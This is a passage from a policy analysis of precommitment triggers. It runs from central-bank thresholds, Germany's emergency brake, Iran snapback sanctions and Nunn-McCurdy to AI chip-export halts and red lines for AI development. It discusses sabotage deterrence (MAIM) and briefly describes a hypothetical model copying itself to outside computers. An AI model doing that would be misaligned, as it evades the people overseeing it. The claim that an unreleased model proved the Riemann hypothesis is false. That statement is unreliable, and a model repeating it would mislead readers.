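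Unemployment reached both thresholds much sooner than the central banks had forecast. In March 2013 most Federal Reserve officials did not expect 6.5% until 2015, according to the San Francisco Fed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2014) reported that the rate fell to 6.3% in April 2014. In Britain, Carney (2013), the governor of the Bank of England, wrote that unemployment was as likely to reach 7% after the third quarter of 2016 as before it. In December 2013 the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) still put the date in the second quarter of 2015. The official figure fell to 6.9% on 16 April 2014, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Unemployment drops below 7%* (2014), about eight months after the Bank announced its threshold.

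British unemployment fell quickly because almost half a million people found work while productivity hardly improved. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) estimated that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP, and it lowered the unemployment rate that it thought the economy could sustain. The signpost had been reached before the condition it was meant to indicate, so the Bank kept its rate at 0.5% and replaced the threshold with a general statement that rates would rise only gradually. It left the rate unchanged until August 2016, when it cut it, and did not raise rates until November 2017.

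The Federal Reserve began to back away from its unemployment threshold earlier, in December 2013, when it signalled that rates would stay near zero "well past the time" unemployment fell below 6.5% (Council on Foreign Relations, *Global Economics Monthly*, 2014). The following March, with unemployment at 6.7%, it dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead (Federal Reserve, 2014). Committee member Narayana Kocherlakota voted against the statement, partly because he thought the new wording created uncertainty about policy. Janet Yellen, the chair, said that economic conditions had changed but the committee's intentions had not (Federal Reserve, *Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2014). The Federal Reserve did not raise rates until December 2015.

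Both banks kept their promises, since they had promised only not to raise rates too early. But both rewrote their guidance shortly before unemployment reached the threshold, and a British company that took 7% unemployment as the signal for higher rates would have expected them more than three years too soon. The threshold did at least make the Bank publish a full assessment of the economy when unemployment came close to it, much as the ten-year review did for the Thames plan.

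### Germany's emergency brake

During the first year of the pandemic, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's 16 states agreed on restrictions, which the states were responsible for carrying out. In March 2021 they agreed on an "emergency brake" to bring back restrictions wherever infections rose too high. Many states interpreted such agreements loosely or did not apply them, according to AFP's *Germany pulls virus 'emergency brake' but not all on board* (2021).

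The federal parliament then made the promise law, and it took effect on 23 April, ten days after cabinet approval. The brake applied to any district where the seven-day total of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people on three consecutive days. Restrictions started two days later. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* states that figures from the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, determined whether a district had crossed the threshold. DW reported that the restrictions included a night-time curfew and limits on private gatherings, and that schools had to close at an infection rate of 165.

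Local leaders had no discretion. In the English translation from Ramstein Air Base, *Law on the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases in Humans* (2021), the measures "shall apply" once a district is over the threshold. A district could leave the brake by staying below 100 for five working days. Otherwise, lifting the measures early required the federal parliament to amend the law or end its formal finding that the country faced an epidemic. According to a document from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, the brake would expire by 30 June 2021 at the latest.

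The national infection rate fell from 103.6 to 96.5 on a Friday in May, its first time below 100 since 20 March. In *COVID-19 incidence rate sinks below 100 for first time since March*, Carter credits the restrictions. The timing is weak evidence that they caused the fall, because vaccination was speeding up and the weather was getting warmer. The brake did achieve uniform enforcement, which the earlier agreements had not.

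Opponents took the law to the Federal Constitutional Court, which refused in May to suspend the curfew. In its final decision in November, five months after the brake had expired, the court rejected the complaints against curfews and contact limits, according to its *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021). A second ruling upheld the school closures. The headnotes of the court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) state that pandemic measures must meet the ordinary standards for restricting fundamental rights "in every respect", so emergency triggers received no special treatment.

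By then some regions had more than 1,000 infections per 100,000 people in a week, ten times the old threshold. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final decisions on the federal emergency brake* describes politicians still shying away from another national lockdown during the change of government. They had some reason to treat infection numbers differently, because vaccines had weakened the link between infections and serious illness, and in September parliament had made hospital admissions the main measure. The expiry date had therefore kept an outdated threshold from triggering school closures, but had also left Germany without an automatic national response in a severe wave.

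### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 reversed the usual effect of a veto. Normally the Security Council must pass a resolution to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can block it. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions they were lifting from Iran even if Russia or China objected. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore let any country in the deal notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning on their own.

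The signpost was vague, and the country making the complaint also judged whether Iran had reached it. The International Atomic Energy Agency measured Iran's uranium, but the resolution did not specify an amount that would bring back sanctions. Iran exceeded the deal's stockpile limit in July 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. Britain, France and Germany waited another six years before using the mechanism.

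The United States tried to trigger the Iran nuclear deal's snapback of UN sanctions in August 2020. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members objected, mostly arguing that a country could not leave the deal and still use its provisions. The Council took no action, and most governments behaved as if the sanctions had not returned. No veto could block the snapback, but its effect still depended on other countries accepting that the country triggering it had the right to do so.

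Britain, France and Germany gave notification on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire. The Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, whereas the deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%. The three governments offered a delay if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for this uranium, but the two sides could not agree.

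On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, five fewer than required. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Russia and China rejected their return as invalid, so the trigger restored the legal obligation but did not secure enforcement by two of Iran's most important partners.

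### Weapons that cost too much

The Nunn-McCurdy rule, which Congress introduced in the early 1980s, ties the future of a major American weapons programme to its cost per unit. As of 2024, a breach was critical if that cost had risen at least 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one. Since 2009, the Pentagon has had to end a programme after a critical breach unless the defence secretary certifies within 60 days that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative will do, and that it meets several other conditions.

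The Pentagon therefore both supplies the cost figures and decides whether to make an exception. The Government Accountability Office, the federal audit office, counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes between 1997 and early 2011, including less serious breaches that required only a report. Cancellations were much rarer. The best-known are a naval missile defence programme in 2001, an armed scout helicopter in 2008 and a new presidential helicopter in 2009.

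In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the Sentinel nuclear missile programme had breached the critical threshold. In July the Pentagon estimated the cost at about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate, and certified the programme anyway. It also withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development and ordered a restructuring. The breach led to a serious review, but the programme continued, as the Air Force wanted.

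Counts of breaches may understate the rule's effect. Some managers probably controlled their costs to avoid a breach, and those programmes do not appear in the figures.

### Which triggers did governments obey?

| Trigger | Signpost and measurer | Response | What it took to stop the response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US budget cuts, 1985 and 2011 | A deficit forecast, from the president's budget office after 1987; in 2011, a committee's failure to agree | Largely across-the-board cuts | A new law | Cuts took effect, then Congress eased many of them |
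| Medicare funding warning, 2003 | General revenue above 45% of costs, as forecast by the trustees | The president proposes a bill and Congress considers it | Nothing | 16 warnings, one presidential proposal, no law by April 2022 |
| Central-bank guidance, 2012 and 2013 | Unemployment of 6.5% or 7%, from official statisticians | Officials reconsider interest rates | A decision by the bank's own committee | Both banks replaced the number and kept rates low |
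| German emergency brake, 2021 | More than 100 infections per 100,000 people, from the Robert Koch Institute | Curfews and contact limits | Action by the federal parliament | Districts applied it until it expired |
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2015 | "Significant non-performance", as judged by a country in the deal | Old sanctions return after 30 days | A Council resolution without a Western veto | Sanctions returned in 2025, but Russia and China rejected them |
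| Nunn-McCurdy rule, early 1980s | Rise in cost per unit, from the Pentagon | The programme ends (since 2009) | A certificate from the defence secretary | 74 breaches from 1997 to early 2011, few cancellations |

Governments most clearly obeyed triggers that took effect when nobody acted. American budget cuts, German curfews and UN sanctions all began because opponents could not gather enough votes to stop them. The Medicare warning, by contrast, required a president and both houses of Congress to do something unpopular, which they could avoid by doing nothing.

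A default does little, however, if one official with a stake in the outcome can override it. Nunn-McCurdy cancels a weapons programme by default, but the defence secretary can save it with a signature and usually has good reasons to want the weapon. The chip trigger with a 90-day waiver would have the same weakness until the waiver ran out. Supporters of the sales would then need a new law, as opponents of the budget cuts did.

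Clear measures and independent measurers seem to help by leaving less to argue about. A German mayor who disliked an infection rate of 120 could not claim that it was below 100 or get a different figure from another office. Central banks could not adjust the unemployment rate to suit their plans. American presidents, by contrast, had an interest in the deficit forecast, which their own staff produced. But the Medicare share is as exact as the German infection rate, so a clear measure is not enough to make politicians act.

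The burden a trigger imposes affects how long people obey it. Germans lived under the brake for about ten weeks and knew when it would end. The budget cuts were due to continue for years, and Congress began raising the caps within ten months. The burden can be political as well as financial. A president could easily send Congress a Medicare bill, but the bill would have to propose higher taxes, higher premiums or lower spending on the elderly.

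Six chosen cases cannot prove that these features make governments obey triggers. All six are well known, partly because something dramatic or absurd happened, and a random sample of triggers might look different. The features also tend to appear together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. A government can also obey a badly designed trigger. The cuts under the 1985 Act went ahead, but the deficit still missed its targets.

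The sanctions on Iran do not fit the pattern well. The measure was vague, the party judging it had a stake in the result, and the sanctions placed a heavy burden on Iran, yet they returned exactly 30 days after the notification. The Security Council's voting rule was strong enough to restore them despite these weaknesses, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them. Both countries disputed the decision and kept control of their own trade. If allies agreed to halt chip sales together on a similarly vague finding, the halt could take effect on time and still fail because one supplier kept shipping.

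## How do rivals and interested parties respond to a published trigger?

A rival that knows a government's trigger can stop just short of it, hide its progress, or buy what it needs before the trigger takes effect. Companies with money at stake can pressure whoever takes the measurement. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. But a secret trigger can't deter a rival, and allies can't plan around it.

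### Stopping just below the limit

The clearest AI example is Nvidia's response to American chip controls. The rules of October 2022 restricted a chip if it exceeded a limit on computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 did both. To comply with the rules, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same computing performance but a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second. It made a similar version of its newer H100 chip, called the H800, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, a strong model.

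In October 2023 officials dropped the data-rate test and set new limits. Because these limits were exact, Nvidia was able to design another chip, the H20, to fit them. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, one participant described the difficulty this way: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Participants disagreed about whether red lines for automated AI research would work, and even supporters saw problems in applying them.

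### Hiding progress

A developer can also keep its best model to itself, so public measurements may lag even if nobody intends to deceive. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and their employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

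Suppose internal models are six months ahead of public ones. If public models have a time horizon of about 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, the best internal models would be at about 127 hours. A government that had to begin its halt at 90 hours would judge from public models that it had about four months left, but internal models would have passed 90 hours nearly two months earlier.

Secrecy at home can also cause a false alarm. If American companies stop releasing their best models, as Anthropic did in late November, while Chinese companies keep releasing theirs, the Chinese models will seem to catch up. A government that had promised to halt chip sales if its lead shrank to nine months, and that compared only public models, might then halt them even though its real lead had not changed.

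A government can require its own developers to report internal results, but it cannot require a rival's developers to do so. A Chinese company that releases models to attract customers or researchers would lose some of both if it hid its progress by holding models back. A state laboratory with no customers would lose less by hiding its models, so officials would have to rely more on signs such as its purchases of chips and electricity.

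### Rushing to finish, and influencing the measurer

Buyers who expect a restriction have a reason to order early. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery that year and the next, amid fears of tighter American controls. The new controls arrived two months later.

Early orders delay the effect of a halt, just as taking longer to carry it out would. The nine-month trigger allowed six months for carrying out a halt. If the rival buys six months' worth of extra chips before the halt, it can continue unaffected for another six months. The lead will shrink by three more months in that time, so the trigger has to be set at 12 months instead of nine. A cap on monthly deliveries would be a better remedy, because it would limit stockpiling without making the trigger more sensitive.

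The organization that measures a signpost may depend on the companies whose models it tests. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath test and had access to a large share of the problems and answers. Epoch had withheld some problems from OpenAI, and the arrangement doesn't show that anyone distorted a score. But a testing institute whose results could stop a multibillion-dollar trade would face much stronger pressure. Exporters would want it to report a comfortable lead over Chinese developers, while companies that compete with those developers might want it to report a narrow one.

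### Does a public promise make a trigger believable?

A published trigger can deter a rival that would lose more by crossing it than it would gain. A rival determined to catch up in AI is unlikely to slow its research just to keep buying foreign chips. It might be willing to keep those chips out of military laboratories, which would be a smaller sacrifice. Triggers based on particular conduct may therefore deter better than triggers based on progress, provided that the rival believes the government will act.

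One theory is that a rival might believe a published trigger because the leader's own voters could punish a failure to act on it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest between two leaders, who can at any point go to war, concede or keep raising the stakes. Conceding brings "audience costs", a political penalty at home that grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who is willing to risk that penalty shows an opponent that they are serious. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

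The earlier chip factory example shows how this could work. Once companies had built the factories, a halt would cost the country a net $4 billion. If leaders thought breaking a public promise would do them $5 billion worth of political harm, they would order the halt. Companies that foresaw this would not build the factories.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would commit them, because they wanted to learn more about the opponent before deciding whether to fight. They left loopholes, which let them later say the opponent's action was not the kind they had meant, or that they would respond by other means. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier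 threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that favoured restraint punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

Supporters of the theory can answer that leaders avoid threats when backing down would hurt them badly, so the largest audience costs never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because an empty threat is bad policy.

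An AI trigger with a number and a deadline would leave fewer loopholes than most threats of war. But voters probably care less about chip exports than about war, and many would judge a broken promise to halt exports by whether they had wanted the halt. A promise therefore adds little unless a rule also makes the halt happen by default.

### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, President Obama told reporters that the movement or use of a large quantity of chemical weapons would be a red line and change his calculations. He did not define the quantity or commit to a response. A year later, Syrian government forces attacked Ghouta, near Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin and killed hundreds of people. Obama asked Congress to authorise air strikes. Before either house had voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed.

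Quillen (2026), in *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, reviews a book by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf that finds the threat had mixed results, though many people remember it as a failed bluff. It didn't prevent the attack, but with Russia's help it largely succeeded in making President Bashar al-Assad surrender his weapons. He kept some, however, and later used chemical weapons again, which led to American strikes during Donald Trump's first term.

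Moran, Bowen and Knopf think Western governments worried too much about whether their threats were credible and too little about what Assad wanted. He feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an American air strike. Obama had also called for him to step down, so respecting the red line did not guarantee that he would stay in power. Quillen finds the argument useful but points out that Assad did not use chemical weapons when rebels overthrew him in 2024, although his power had never been in greater danger.

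Like the designers of the A800, Assad could achieve much of what he wanted with something that seemed to fall outside the limit. He repeatedly used chlorine, which drew little international response until 2018, when an attack on Douma killed dozens of people and the United States, France and Britain launched strikes.

A chip trigger would also need to reassure the rival that sales will continue if it stays below the trigger. Otherwise, it has no reason to do so. Washington has tightened its chip controls several times since 2022, so Chinese officials may expect to lose access whatever they do. In that case, a published trigger would give them more reason to stockpile chips than to hold back.

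### A trigger for sabotage

Some strategists propose a much more dangerous response than a halt to exports. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

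1. espionage against AI developers
2. covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

They want each side's readiness to take these steps to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

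The trigger is vaguer than the responses, which are fairly specific. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The state's leaders would therefore have to guess what foreign officials believed.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and others must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. Hendrycks had suggested a line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this comes so late that it leaves little time to respond. Developers could also approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

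Anthropic's experience supports this objection. Anthropic and METR had internal evidence, yet they left it unclear whether the company had crossed its own, much lower threshold for AI research in July or only in November. A foreign intelligence service would probably have much less evidence.

Inspections could help, but MIRI sees a circular problem in Hendrycks and colleagues' suggestion that states demand them by threatening sabotage. Without inspections, a state may not know when its threat applies. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, likewise argues that unclear red lines and limited visibility make nuclear deterrence a poor model for AI. MIRI would prefer an earlier line that is easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

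Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years, which would be long enough to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line as vague as "AGI" would be useless, and they expect states to clarify their limits through continuing talks.

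The power grid example is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. It is also a poor comparison, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company can automate its research gradually and in private. An ambiguous limit is less of a problem when both sides can see how close they are to it.

The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide what others need to measure. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller lists concealing AI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack. States could also protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if they succeeded, deterrence would rest on threats of missile strikes alone and become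 dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such protection would be expensive, and that a state that built it while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That is plausible for a huge underground data centre, but ordinary protection against theft would look much the same whether a state planned to dominate its rivals or only to guard its companies' secrets.

A false alarm would also do far more harm than in the chip example, because a mistaken strike on a data centre could start a war. Officials would need to be much surer before acting, unless they thought missing a real threat would be even worse. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's success could threaten a state's survival. Because either mistake could be so harmful, small differences in judgement could decide whether a state attacked.

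### When several states must act together

If a halt to chip sales works only when every supplier joins in, each government also has to predict what the others will do. *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) studied this kind of problem with a threshold game, in which players pay into a common fund and all suffer a loss if the total falls short of a threshold. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) summarises this research as showing that contributions collapse when players don't know where the threshold is, even among those who would prefer to cooperate.

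An invented example with ten countries shows why. Each country can buy units of restraint for $1 billion each, and each loses $20 billion if the total is too low to prevent a disaster. If everyone knows that 100 units are needed, a country that expects the others to buy ten units each should also buy ten, because buying none would save it $10 billion but lose it $20 billion.

Now suppose the number needed could be anything from 50 to 150, with each number equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $0.2 billion to the country that pays for it and $2 billion to all ten together. The group would gain from buying more, but no single country would gain from paying for another unit itself. If the range is only 95 to 105, each unit cuts the risk by ten percentage points and is worth $2 billion to the buyer, so a country gains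 by continuing to buy. In this example, cooperation becomes much harder to sustain once the range is wider than 20 units.

Players in a laboratory risk small sums and have no intelligence services or allies, so the experiment can't show how governments would behave. Governments also choose their triggers, unlike thresholds in nature. Allies can agree on a trigger's exact value even when they don't know where the real danger begins, which would at least remove the uncertainty about when each has promised to act.

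Mengesha applies the point to AI developers. Their safety policies state what each company will do when its own model crosses a threshold, but not how its decision fits with those of other companies, cloud providers and governments. Suppose a model copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself. Its developer might expect the cloud provider to shut it down, while the provider waits for instructions from a government that is waiting for the developer's assessment. Each could have a sensible plan and the response could still fail. (Some companies' policies do mention rivals, but mainly as a reason to loosen safeguards.)

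Mengesha's remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file their triggers, planned actions and reserved resources. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations with good plans might gain access to public computing power or government contracts, and some might post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

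The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed restricted to those who needed them. Mengesha admits that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that the registry could create false confidence. Rival states would also have reasons to hide their abilities, so he suggests starting within one country or between allies. A registry shared between allies would suit a joint halt to chip sales, where the suppliers need to know each other's plans but the customer does not.

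### Secret, public or partly secret?

The nine-month trigger could take any of the three forms in the table.

| Design | What the rival knows | What the government gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret trigger | Neither the measure nor the value | A measurement that is harder to manipulate | Deterrence, planning by companies, and public pressure to act |
| Published trigger | Sales stop at a nine-month lead | A clear warning and a visible record of any override | Protection against rivals who stop just short or buy early |
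| Published signpost, secret value | Sales depend on the lead, but not at what level they stop | Some deterrence, with no exact limit to aim at | Certainty for companies, and an easy way to check whether ministers kept their word |

A secret trigger works best for early preparation, such as drafting an export rule, because nobody outside the government needs to respond. It is a weak precommitment, since ministers can ignore or change it without anyone noticing. If the trigger leaks, the government also loses the main advantage of secrecy.

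A published trigger is better than a secret one when the government wants to change what other people do. Domestic companies need to know the limit before they decide whether to build factories, and a default rule that cancels their licences would normally have to be public. Publishing does the least harm when manipulating the trigger would set back whoever does it. For example, a rival that built fewer data centres to stay under a limit would slow its own progress, whereas one that held back a finished model would not.

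If a government publishes what it measures but keeps the trigger value secret, a rival will find it harder to stop just short of the trigger. Suppose the rival thinks the trigger is equally likely to be a lead of anywhere between eight and 12 months. If it reduces the lead to nine months, there is a 75% chance that it has crossed the trigger, whereas it could safely come very close to a published nine-month trigger. A cautious rival would therefore stay further back, but a bold one might still risk crossing the trigger, and any rival would know which measurement to hide.

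The government could restore some accountability by giving the value to an independent auditor in a sealed document and publishing it when the trigger expires. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the document, a string of characters that would reveal any later change. The document would also need some random text, or a rival could try every plausible number of months until one produced the same fingerprint. Once the value was published, the public would learn whether ministers had ignored their own trigger, though perhaps a year too late to act.
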